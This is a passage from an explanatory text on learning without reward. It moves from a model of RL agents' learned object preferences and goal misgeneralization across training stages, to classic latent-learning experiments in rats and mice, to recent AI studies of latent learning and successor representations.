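Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent's choices among 276 pairs therefore mostly follow from a single ranking of 24 objects, although nothing in the training required this.

### What the agents preferred

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only slightly favoured diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature. Black had the least, probably because the walls were also black, so a network that responded to black would have responded to every wall.

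Langosco and colleagues' agents seemed to prefer colour to shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek later traced much of that preference to single colour channels. Brown and Young used different objects from Langosco and colleagues, and images with four times as many pixels. Salience depends on the combination of network and images, so neither result shows that agents in general prefer shape or colour.

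Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. Afterwards it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, a feature that belonged only to the first goal ended with a much higher score than in agents that had never trained on it.

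When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The averages over all such agents followed the same pattern. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change what the agent preferred, but order made little difference when the goals had no feature in common.

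Rewards during training give little sign of this. They often dropped when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. In some agents they did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

### The model as a projection

Brown and Young's model predicts these preferences from a description of the training alone. It describes an object by a list φ with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks. Ten hidden numbers, w, change during training, and a salience matrix S converts them into the values of the ten features. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features:

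v = φ · Sw

The chance that the modelled agent goes to the goal instead of reaching nothing is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training raises

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) is largest when the agent is undecided, at p = ½, and τ sets how much that counts. Without the second term, v would keep rising forever. Working out how J changes with w gives

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The last factor gives the direction of the change, which stays the same throughout a stage with one goal and no distractor. The rest only sets its size. The change stops when 1 − τv is zero, which happens when v reaches a target T = 1/τ. The hidden numbers therefore move in a straight line from where they were until the goal is worth T:

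w_new = w_old + [(T − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

Many settings of w would make the goal worth T, and together they form a plane. The line meets this plane at a right angle, so training ends at the point on the plane nearest to where it began, which is called a projection. Each new goal has its own plane, and each stage of training starts where the last one ended. Earlier goals still affect w because each stage changes the old values only as much as needed to make the new goal worth T.

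This update closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Since 1 − τv equals τ(T − v), each step is proportional to the gap between the target T and the combined value v of the features present. If S has entries only on its diagonal, so that each feature has its own hidden number, the squares of those entries act as the saliences α_i. The factor p(1 − p) changes the speed of learning but not its endpoint. The targets differ, however, because λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule depends on the size of the outcome, while Brown and Young fit τ to the agents' choices. Off-diagonal entries in S also let training change the value of an absent feature, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not allow.

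### A red cross followed by a red ring

Suppose all features are equally salient and start at 0, and the target total is 10. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 5 because it is red. Red and ring share the remaining 5 equally, which brings red to 7.5 and ring to 2.5. Cross stays at 5 because it does not appear in this training.

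| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Red ring only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |

The agent trained last on the red ring now values the red cross more than the ring. It reliably reaches the ring when the ring is the only object in the maze, so its training rewards look perfect. When both are present, it tends to go to the cross. This is goal misgeneralization, and the proxy goal comes from an earlier training stage, when it was the intended goal.

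This is only partial blocking. Kamin's noise predicted the whole shock by itself, but a red object always has a shape too, so red shared the prediction with shape. The first stage therefore left red at 5 instead of 10, and the ring could still gain something.

A target of 10 also exaggerates the effect. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a target of about 1.4. With that target and equal saliences, the gap between the red cross and the red ring would be about 0.36 instead of 2.5. The agent would then go to the cross in about 59% of the mazes where it reached either object.

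The fitted saliences are far from equal. Brown and Young read them from the matrix SSᵀ, whose diagonal gives the strength of each feature.

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Circle | 2.8 |
| Green | 2.8 |
| Black | 1.6 |
| Hollow diamond | 1.4 |

The figures for green, circle and hollow diamond are less direct than the others because no agent had a goal with any of these features. The off-diagonal entries show which features the agents confuse. The entry for diamond and circle is 1.3, so training on a diamond also makes circles more attractive. The entry for cross and ring is −1.5, so training on one makes the other less attractive.

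These figures reproduce the example of the red diamond and the red cross. With a target of 10 and values that start at 0, training on the red cross alone gives cross a value of 6.7 and red a value of 3.3. Training on the red diamond first gives red 5.6 and diamond 4.4, and pushes cross slightly below zero. Training on the red cross afterward raises red to 7.5 but cross to only 2.5. The red diamond then has a total value of about 11.7, still higher than the red cross at 10.

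### Can a second stage undo the first?

In these examples the second stage cannot lower the value of the old goal, because the old goal never appears in it. The model suggests a remedy. When a maze contains both a goal and a distractor, the direction of change with equal saliences becomes

(1 − p_goal) φ_goal − p_distractor φ_distractor

Suppose the trainer puts unrewarded red crosses into the mazes where the agent learns to reach red rings. The mazes with both objects are distinguishing cases, since the agent now misses the reward if it goes to the cross. The features of the goal, the ring, gain value and those of the distractor, the cross, lose it. A feature they share, such as red, changes only in proportion to the chance that the agent reaches neither object. At first the agent nearly always goes to the cross, so the ring shape gains about as much value as the cross shape loses, and red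 hardly changes.

Brown and Young's results give this equation some support. They fitted a model only to agents trained without distractors, and it predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors almost as well as their main model predicted the choices of all the agents.

### How much does the order matter?

Brown and Young scored each model by its loss, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the observed share of each result and q is the predicted share. Perfect predictions give a loss of 0. They compared the full model with simpler or different ones. They also fitted each model to the one-stage agents alone and used it to predict the two-stage agents.

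| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, without confusion | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| No confusion between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Gives every result the same chance | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

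The model that ignores the first stage does much worse than the full model, which is good evidence that early goals persist. The evidence that order matters is weaker, because a model that treats the stages as simultaneous fits nearly as well, although it falls further behind when predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but fairly small effect, and that their model may not describe it correctly.

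Part of the explanation may be that their tests seldom reveal the effect. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had two goals that shared exactly one feature. With the red cross and red ring, simultaneous training would bring red to 6.7 and the two shapes to 3.3 each. The order-blind model would therefore fail to predict the agent's preference for the cross over the ring, but it would correctly predict that the agent prefers either goal to a black diamond. Most of the 276 pairs are more like the comparison with the black diamond than the one between the two goals.

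Adding up the values of separate features is also a simplification. Brown and Young calculated that a model giving each agent its own value for every feature could achieve a loss no lower than 0.1247. With a separate value for every whole object, the lowest possible loss was 0.0921. So an agent's preference for a red cross is not always the sum of its preferences for red things and for crosses. Some theories of animal learning likewise treat a combination of cues as a separate cue.

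All the agents had the same network design, RL algorithm and kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each training history was run with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training could differ considerably from seed to seed, so a difference between two agents in Brown and Young's study could be partly due to chance. The study's averages are more reliable because they combine many agents with similar histories. Longer training might weaken the effects, because networks that train for much longer sometimes stop using the features they learned first.

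## What do animals learn about a maze without reward?

Under Hull's theory, a rat should learn little during hours when nothing it does earns a reward, because learning requires a reinforcer after the response, as *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains. Tolman thought that a rat learns the layout of a maze just by running through it, and that food only gives the rat a reason to use what it knows.

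### The sudden drop in errors

Hugh Blodgett tested what rats learn about a maze without reward at Berkeley in 1929. His rats ran once a day through a maze of six units, each with a true path and a blind alley, and he counted every entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second from day 7, and a third from day 3. Until then, the second and third groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run, so the meal came too late to reinforce any particular turn.

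The first group's errors fell steadily. The other two groups hardly improved while the maze had no food, but their errors dropped steeply the day after they first found food there. The drop took a day because the rats found the food only at the end of a run, too late to affect that run.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a maze of 14 units.

| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Errors |
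|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | Never | Fell slightly |
| Fed late | From day 11 | Fell slightly until day 11, then sharply on day 12 |

Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, rats first fed late in the experiment did as well as those that had found food every day. *Tell me why* adds that the late-fed rats eventually ran faster.

On day 12, the late-fed rats performed as well as the always-fed rats after only one rewarded run, so they must have learned a good deal during the ten runs without food, even though their errors did not show it. Blodgett called this latent learning. If food were necessary for learning, the late-fed rats should have needed about as many rewarded runs as the others. For example, if each rewarded run closed 10% of the remaining distance to full habit strength, as in Hull's formula, an always-fed rat's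 habit would be at 69% of full strength by the start of day 12, after 11 rewarded runs, and a late-fed rat's would be at 10%.

The drop in errors doesn't show whether the rats had learned a map of the maze or only which openings lead to dead ends, since either would let them make few errors once they wanted to reach the end.

### Food on the left, water on the right

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, avoided this ambiguity by using a simpler maze. Spence was an unlikely source of support for Tolman, since *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes him as perhaps the most prominent animal psychologist on Hull's side of the dispute.

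In one experiment, rats ran a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each day's runs, but they still ran because the experimenters moved them to a cage with other rats after each run. For seven days, each rat made two runs a day to each side. The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite.

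During training, both arms had led to the same mild reward equally often, so neither turn should have become the stronger habit. The rats had learned where the food and water were while they wanted neither, and their later hunger or thirst determined which piece of knowledge they used. The experiment raised the value of an outcome after training, whereas outcome devaluation lowers it.

The result did not hold when the rats had a strong need during training. Spence and Lippitt also trained thirsty rats with water on one side and food on the other. When they later made these rats hungry, the rats kept going to the side where they had drunk. Perhaps thirst had narrowed what they learned, much as hunger seems to have done in the experiment by Bruner and colleagues. But the rats had also been rewarded with water for turning that way, and they may have kept doing so out of habit even though they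 remembered where the food was. The experimenters counted only which way the rats went, which does not show whether the rats had failed to learn where the food was or were following a habit.

Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the field in 1951 and sorted its experiments into four designs. Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) describes the results of each design.

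| Before the test | At the test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs through an empty maze, as in Blodgett's experiment | Food appears at the end | Mostly positive, with a few failures |
| Hours of free exploration in an empty maze | Food appears | Mostly positive, and the easiest to interpret |
| Runs past food or water by rats that want neither | Rats become hungry or thirsty | Contradictory |
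| Runs by hungry or thirsty rats past the reward they do not need | Rats come to need that reward | Contradictory |

Exploring an empty maze therefore usually helps rats once food is placed in it. There is much weaker evidence that rats remember where a particular reward was if they didn't want it at the time, although this finding would support Tolman most directly. The results conflict despite many studies. Thistlethwaite's review had 76 references, and Philip Jensen counted at least 30 further studies in the next six years.

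### Was the maze really unrewarding?

Hull's followers replied that even an empty maze contains rewards. A hungry rat that reaches the end leaves the maze for its home cage, where it will eventually eat. *Tell me why* gives this as the reason Tolman and Honzik's rats improved slightly even when they were never fed in the maze. A turn into a blind alley delays the exit, so the correct turn should be strengthened slightly more than the wrong one. Reynolds's repetition of Blodgett's experiment fits this reply, because the unrewarded rats improved noticeably before any food arrived, which means their learning was not entirely latent.

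A slight difference in habit could also produce a sudden drop in errors. Hull's later theory multiplies habit and drive by a third term, incentive, which depends on the reward the rat has been getting. In simplified form, the tendency to make a response is

E = H × D × K

where H is habit strength, D is drive and K is incentive. Hull also assumed that these tendencies fluctuate at random from moment to moment, so the weaker of two responses sometimes wins.

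Suppose ten runs without food have given the correct turn a habit strength of 0.4 and the wrong turn 0.3, and that D is 1. Leaving the maze is a poor incentive, so K is 0.2 and the two tendencies differ by only 0.02. Finding food raises K to 1 and the difference to 0.1. If this difference fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of 0.06, the rat's chance of turning correctly rises from 63% to 95%. In a maze with 14 choices, its errors fall from about five to fewer than one, although neither habit strength has changed.

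Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl proposed a similar explanation based on drive. When a rat first finds food in the maze, it comes to associate the sight of the maze with food. The next day, that sight adds to the rat's hunger, and the stronger drive multiplies the small difference between the habits.

These explanations account well for the error curves, but if they are right, Tolman was partly right too. Under them, food no longer has to build the habit on each run and mainly determines how strongly the rat acts on habits it already has. It is still disputed whether some small reward must have built those habits, and whether they are connections to turns or knowledge of the maze.

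The incentive term does not explain the Y-maze result. If the left and right turns have equal habit strengths, the difference between them is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by any drive or incentive. A follower of Hull can use his idea that part of the response to food comes to occur early in the run, and suppose that this happens even in a sated rat and steers the rat left once it is hungry. With this addition, part of the theory functions much like an expectation of food on the left.

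### Separating exploration from the exit

If leaving the maze is the hidden reward, it should matter where the rat is when it leaves. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that varied this location. One group of rats explored an empty maze for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed each rat from wherever it was. Other groups had no chance to explore.

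Once there was food in the maze, the rats that had always been removed from its future location learned fastest. Rats removed from arbitrary places learned more slowly, but still faster than rats that had not explored. Being removed from the food's future location therefore helped, as Hull's followers would expect. But this can't explain why the second group learned faster than the rats that had not explored, since that group's exits did not favour the route to the food.

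Sutherland and Linggard found that rats can benefit even from experience with the wrong destination. Before the rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool, one group was placed on a platform at the correct location, a second on a platform elsewhere in the same pool, and a third in an unrelated pool in another room. The first group then found the hidden platform quickly. The second group was slower than the third at first, but overtook it after learning the correct location. The second group had apparently learned something about the room that remained useful when the goal moved. However, a platform gives a swimming rat some relief, so this experience was not free of reward.

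Philip Jensen tested another explanation that requires neither a map nor a reward. According to the elicitation theory of his supervisor, M. R. Denny, a rat in a blind alley is briefly stuck with the same sights and soon tires of them, so it comes to avoid blind alleys. The layout of such mazes also makes the rat spend more time on the true path than anywhere else. Either effect could reduce its later errors.

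In Jensen's first experiment, some rats explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days, while others spent the same time in a smaller maze. When the time ran out, he removed the explorers from wherever they were. All the rats then had 16 runs with food in the larger maze, and the explorers took significantly more direct routes. In the second experiment, he blocked the entrances to the blind alleys while the rats explored, so they knew only the true path. In the third, he removed all the blocks, leaving a network of connected corridors with no blind alleys and many routes to the food. The explorers had no advantage in either of these experiments.

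Jensen concluded that exploration had helped in the first experiment mainly by teaching rats to avoid blind alleys. Jensen also concluded that the third result was a problem for Tolman's theory, because a rat that had built a map during six hours in the network should have been able to use it.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The first two experiments had only 21 rats each, so a moderate advantage could have gone undetected. In the second, the blind alleys were new to the explorers at the test, so even a rat that knew the true path well might have gone to look at them. In the third, the rats did not know in advance where the food would be, and there were so many routes to it that a rat without a map would not have lost much time. Still, avoiding dead ends is a real alternative to a map in any maze where errors are entries into dead ends, including the mazes of Blodgett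 and of Tolman and Honzik.

### How textbooks tell the story

Textbooks usually leave out these complications. A graph caption in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* says that the late-fed rats had learned a lot about the maze "even though they had never received reinforcements". It also notes that the never-fed rats improved somewhat, which led Hull's followers to look for hidden rewards.

In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found several persistent errors. Textbooks claimed that latent learning experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, and that behaviourist theories could not explain the results. They presented the cognitive map as the only possible explanation and seldom questioned whether such maps exist. They also described B. F. Skinner as a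 stimulus-response theorist who thought that learning requires reinforcement, which Jensen considers a misrepresentation.

Some textbooks are more careful. Ormrod (2008) concludes only that reinforcement is "perhaps" less critical to learning than behaviourists had suggested. But Abramson (2013) complains in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution* that introductory books present the most extreme behaviourist positions and omit the neobehaviourists, such as Hull and Spence, whose theories had terms for drive and incentive as well as habit. A student who has never heard of these terms will naturally think that the drop on day 12 refuted behaviourism.

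Robert Jensen's criticism is fair, since MacCorquodale and Meehl could explain the error curves without a map, but their explanation may still be wrong. The behavior of the sated rats in the Y-maze is harder to explain unless the rats knew something about what lay at the end of each arm, but this result is less typical of the evidence. Rosenberg (2022), in *Innate Navigation*, notes that attempts to replicate Tolman's core results have generally been inconsistent.

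### Mice alone in a labyrinth

In the classic experiments, people put hungry animals in a maze and took them out again. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice enter and leave as they chose. They connected each mouse's home cage to a dark labyrinth by a tunnel and left the mouse alone for seven hours. The corridors split at 63 junctions and ended in 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end supplied drops of water. Ten others had food and water in their cages, and their labyrinth contained neither. The researchers excluded one of these ten because it hardly entered the labyrinth.

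The unrewarded mice spent 44% of the night in the labyrinth, almost as much as the thirsty mice, which spent 47%. To compare how efficiently they explored, Rosenberg and colleagues counted how many visits to dead ends a mouse made before it had seen 32 different ones, which is half of the total. They called this number N₃₂ and defined efficiency as

E = 32 / N₃₂

An explorer that never repeats a visit scores 1, and an agent that chose at random at every junction scored 0.23. The thirsty mice averaged 0.385 and the unrewarded mice 0.384, so water made almost no difference to how well they explored.

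Efficient exploration does not necessarily show that an animal has a map of the maze. The mice seldom turned back at a junction, tended to alternate left and right turns, and slightly preferred side branches to going straight. Simulated agents with only these tendencies, which require remembering just the last move, explored about 87% as efficiently as the mice.

The mice's first trips home are better evidence that they learn without practice or reward. Nearly all the mice, including those without water in the labyrinth, began their first trip home at a dead end deep inside and went straight to the exit. This took six correct choices in a row, each among three options. Many of the return routes shared only the central junction with the route in, so the mice were not simply retracing their steps. Their preference for side branches, which often led outwards, may have helped, but it was mild.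 Home was presumably attractive, which gave the mice a reason to use what they knew, but they had made no earlier successful return that could have reinforced the route.

The thirsty mice could learn the route from the entrance to the water and the routes from elsewhere at different times. One mouse found the water after 75 seconds in the labyrinth. At 1,380 seconds, it suddenly began collecting water five times as often. It did not begin making long, direct trips to the water from distant parts of the labyrinth until 2,070 seconds, and this second change did not increase how often it drank. At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed sudden changes of this kind. Counting rewards would not have revealed the later improvement in this mouse's knowledge of the labyrinth, just as counting errors did not reveal what Blodgett's rats knew.

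No one yet knows whether the unrewarded mice had a hidden map of the labyrinth. Rosenberg and colleagues saw no sudden change in the mice's routes, but these mice had no particular place to reach. The obvious test is to make one of these mice thirsty later, put water at one dead end, and compare that mouse with one new to the labyrinth. The researchers left this for future work.

### Is curiosity a reward?

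The unrewarded mice chose to explore for hours, so exploring may itself have been a reward. If so, no maze experiment is free of reward, and Hull's followers could still claim that learning requires reward.

The mice were most likely to enter the labyrinth immediately after returning to the cage, and the rate of entry fell by a factor of four over the next minute. This does not look like curiosity acting as a drive in Hull's sense. Exploring should reduce such a drive as eating reduces hunger, so a mouse should be least likely to explore when it has just finished exploring. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a mouse may run home only to check that the way out is still open, or that the cage seems dullest just after the labyrinth.

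Curiosity might be rewarding in some other way, but that would not explain why rats learn the route to an empty box at the end of the maze in particular, because a first visit to a blind alley would be at least as rewarding. If every new sight counts as a reward, experimenters can never withhold reward, so they cannot test the claim that learning requires it.

### Virtual corridors without water

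Recent brain recordings show more directly what changes without reward. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) held mice by the head on a floating ball surrounded by screens, so that the mice moved through virtual corridors as they ran. Photographs of natural textures, such as leaves or circles, covered the corridor walls. One group could get water in one of two corridors and learned to lick there before it arrived. A second group, which was not thirsty, ran through the same corridors without water. A control group ran through corridors with plain stripes on the walls.

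The researchers recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. After training, many more neurons in one region responded differently to the two corridors. This happened in both the rewarded and unrewarded mice, but not in the mice that had seen only gratings. So learning to lick in the right corridor had not caused most of the change. If Zhong and colleagues had recorded only the rewarded mice, they could easily have attributed the change to the reward.

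The researchers then tested whether this change was useful. Eleven mice ran through the textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no experience of virtual corridors. All the mice then had five days of training in which one textured corridor supplied water. The water came automatically on the first day, and after that the mice had to lick for it. The mice that already knew the textures could tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick. One of them stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. The other two groups could not yet do this that day, but they did well by the end of the week.

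The group with gratings is a control for familiarity with the apparatus. These mice were just as used to the ball, the screens and the running, so familiarity does not explain the faster learning. The groups were small, especially the one with no experience, but as in Blodgett's experiment, experience without reward had little visible effect until a reward made it useful.

These mice seem to have learned what the corridor walls looked like rather than where each part of the pattern was, so they probably had not learned a map. When Zhong and colleagues swapped sections of the rewarded corridor, trained mice still licked in it about as much as before, and neurons responded to the same patterns in their new positions. Learning to tell two textures apart would also help a rat in a maze, because it would recognise landmarks more easily. Faster learning after exploration is therefore not by itself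 evidence that a rat knows the layout.

Zhong and colleagues found one kind of neural activity only in mice trained with water. In a region nearer the front of the visual cortex, some neurons became active in the corridor where the mouse expected water. Their activity began several seconds before the first lick and fell sharply once the water was due. At first this signal also appeared in a new corridor with a similar leaf texture, where it was stronger on runs when the mouse licked. After a week without water in that corridor, the mice stopped licking there and the signal was suppressed. Other visual neurons came to distinguish the two leaf corridors in both rewarded and unrewarded mice.

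## Can AI agents use what they learned without reward?

Blodgett's rats, and later Tolman and Honzik's, explored a maze without food, then made few errors once they found food there. An AI agent also encounters many things in training that earn it no reward, such as the dead ends, corners and side corridors a simulated mouse passes on its way to the cheese. If the mouse could later use what it saw there to reach something else, it would have learned more than it needed to get the cheese.

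### Objects the agent only passed

*Latent learning: episodic memory complements parametric learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents can use what they learned without reward, using simulated mazes inspired by the rat experiments. Each maze was a fixed grid of rooms containing 20 objects. The agent could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it, and a cue told it which object to find. During training, only 15 of the objects in each maze were targets. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. These five differed from maze to maze, so an agent that had never looked for the red sphere in one maze had practised finding it in others and knew what the cue meant.

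Some agents learned by RL from images, in 3,072 mazes of 7 × 7 rooms. In each episode, they had to reach five targets, one after another, in the same maze. Other agents received 100 smaller mazes as text and learned by imitation to predict the next move on the best route to the target.

Both kinds of agent were much worse at reaching the five unpractised objects than at reaching practised ones from new starting points. They sometimes reached an unpractised object, but an agent can do that by wandering until the object comes into view.

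The researchers then trained and tested agents that also received records of past episodes, at least one of which contained information relevant to reaching the current target. The RL agents also received some irrelevant episodes chosen at random, but the imitation agents did not. With these records, both kinds of agent reached the unpractised objects significantly more often, though still far less often than the practised ones.

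The researchers' program selected the records using prior information about which ones were relevant. For the imitation agents, it also had to pick episodes that began at or near the agent's current position. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use the right memory when given it, but not that they could find it themselves.

The records also helped only agents that had learned to use them. RL agents trained with one target per episode, or in only 100 mazes, did poorly on the unpractised objects even with records. When an episode has five targets in a row, an agent does better if it remembers what it passed on the way to the first, so training favours using such memories.

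Lampinen and colleagues see a gap here between AI and animals, citing rats that wanted neither food nor water during training but later found both. But their agents always had a target when they passed the other objects. The closest match to these agents is a thirsty rat that runs past food on its way to water. When Spence and Lippitt later made such rats hungry, the rats kept going to the water. Other experiments of this kind gave contradictory results. So the agents' failure may be more like the rats' behaviour than the paper suggests.

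### Why ordinary training leaves the knowledge hard to use

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its output on the training tasks. In an episode where the target is the blue pyramid, it adjusts them so that the agent uses what it has seen to choose the correct next move towards the pyramid. The same observations may also show the way to the red sphere, but the episode doesn't train the agent to move towards the sphere, or to remember the way there for later, when those observations are no longer in view.

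The agents could not have ignored the other objects, because their training also required them to reconstruct what they saw. Lampinen and colleagues distinguished more clearly between storing information and using it by training language models on 4,096 artificial codebooks. Each codebook listed 40 symbols, each paired with a code symbol. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the list but never in an encoded training message.

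After training, a model could recite these pairs, and it could encode messages with them if the codebook was in its input. Without the codebook, it scored close to zero on messages made entirely of these symbols. The pairs were stored in its weights, but the model could not apply them to a task it had never used them for. Models that received the relevant training documents did well on the same test.

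A similar test used reversed facts. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" might be able to say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. Retrieving the original sentence largely solved this problem, while retrieving irrelevant sentences did not help. As in the mazes, the model needed practice at using its input. If no training document contained both a fact and its reverse, a model with retrieval answered only about 12% of the reversed questions.

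Networks can sometimes succeed without retrieval. If all the other birds in the training data have wings, a model may correctly answer that eagles have wings without having read that they do. Lampinen and colleagues therefore limit their claim to cases where such associations are not enough to produce the answer. Designers could also have an agent practise extra goals during training, but they would have to guess which goals would matter later.

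### Does unrewarded practice help a language model?

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models show latent learning. In the first phase of training, each model wrote four answers to each mathematics problem. No one checked the answers, and the algorithm treated them all as equally good. In the second phase, correct answers earned a reward. The researchers compared these models with copies that trained with rewards throughout. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six mathematics tests.

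| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved in the unrewarded phase, and every model scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher with two phases than with rewards throughout. This small advantage may not be real. Xiong and colleagues report the best result from each training run and do not say whether both schedules involved the same total amount of training. Two of the tests are also so short that one answer changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. Qwen 1.5B gained the most, and five extra correct answers on those two tests account for about four fifths of its gain.

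The language model improved more in the unrewarded phase, but this phase does not match the rats' condition. A rat exploring an empty maze finds out where each opening leads. The model saw only the problems and its own answers, so it got no new information about whether its methods worked.

The phase was not really unrewarded either. In the usual form of this algorithm, an answer with reward r_i has the "advantage"

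A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Xiong and colleagues set the advantage of every answer to 1, so the algorithm reinforced right and wrong answers alike. Hull would have called this rewarding every response. An advantage of 0 would be closer to a maze without food, but then the model would have learned nothing.

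Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that their procedure can improve performance. The proof assumes that the better a word is, the more the current model already favours it relative to a fixed reference model. If the model instead favoured worse words, reinforcing its preferences could reduce its performance.

The formula they used suggests another explanation. It divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so training pushes up the probability of a word in a 100-word answer five times as strongly as that of a word in a 500-word answer. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, short answers become more likely at the expense of long ones. This is in effect a hidden reward for brevity, much as leaving the maze may have been a hidden reward for Tolman's rats. It could help a model that tends to ramble until it runs out of space. Comparing the length of answers before and after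 the phase would show whether this happened.

The results for Llama 8B also suggest that some of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Before training, it scored 23.0% on a set of school-level problems, about half the score of the smaller Llama 3B. After the unrewarded phase, it scored 64.4%. The larger model was probably at least as good at arithmetic from the start and learned to present its answers in a form the scoring program accepted.

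*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes language agents trained in conditions closer to the rats'. The agents tried their own actions at points along an expert's route through a task. On a flight-booking website, for instance, an agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The agents then learned to predict the result of each action, which taught them how the website worked without any reward.

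The agents next learned to imitate the expert. Across eight environments, agents with this early experience did better than agents that had only imitated. Where the researchers could add RL afterwards, the early experience also led to substantially better final performance. The comparison with Blodgett's unfed rats is still imperfect, because the expert's examples showed the agents what the task was, whereas the rats had no sign of where food would later appear.

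### The successor representation

Designers can also build an agent that stores its knowledge in a form it can use for any goal. The hippocampal system in Geerts and colleagues' model did this. It stored how often the agent could expect to visit each location and multiplied each number by the reward at that location. Researchers call these stored predictions a successor representation, and an agent can keep a separate one for each action.

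Take a Y-maze like Spence and Lippitt's, with food on the left and water on the right. It has three states: the junction, the left end and the right end. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has explored both arms stores these predictions:

| Action at the junction | Visits to the junction | Visits to the left end | Visits to the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Turn right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

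If the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, all three rewards are 0, so each turn is worth 0. Now suppose it becomes hungry, and food is worth 10. Turning left is immediately worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while turning right is still worth 0. If it becomes thirsty instead, the values are reversed. The predictions in the table do not change, and the agent chooses correctly on its first run, as most of Spence and Lippitt's sated rats did. A model-free agent that stored only one value for each turn would have to try the left arm while hungry before it could prefer that arm.

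*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as a compromise between model-free and model-based learning. An agent that stores long-run predictions can choose actions faster than one that plans step by step, but it can handle fewer kinds of change.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) showed both the benefit and the limit of the successor representation in simulated mazes. An agent first explored a maze at random. They then placed it directly at a rewarded location, so it had never been rewarded for a run from the start. When first tested from the start, it took the shortest route, while a simpler agent without the successor representation had to search for a route.

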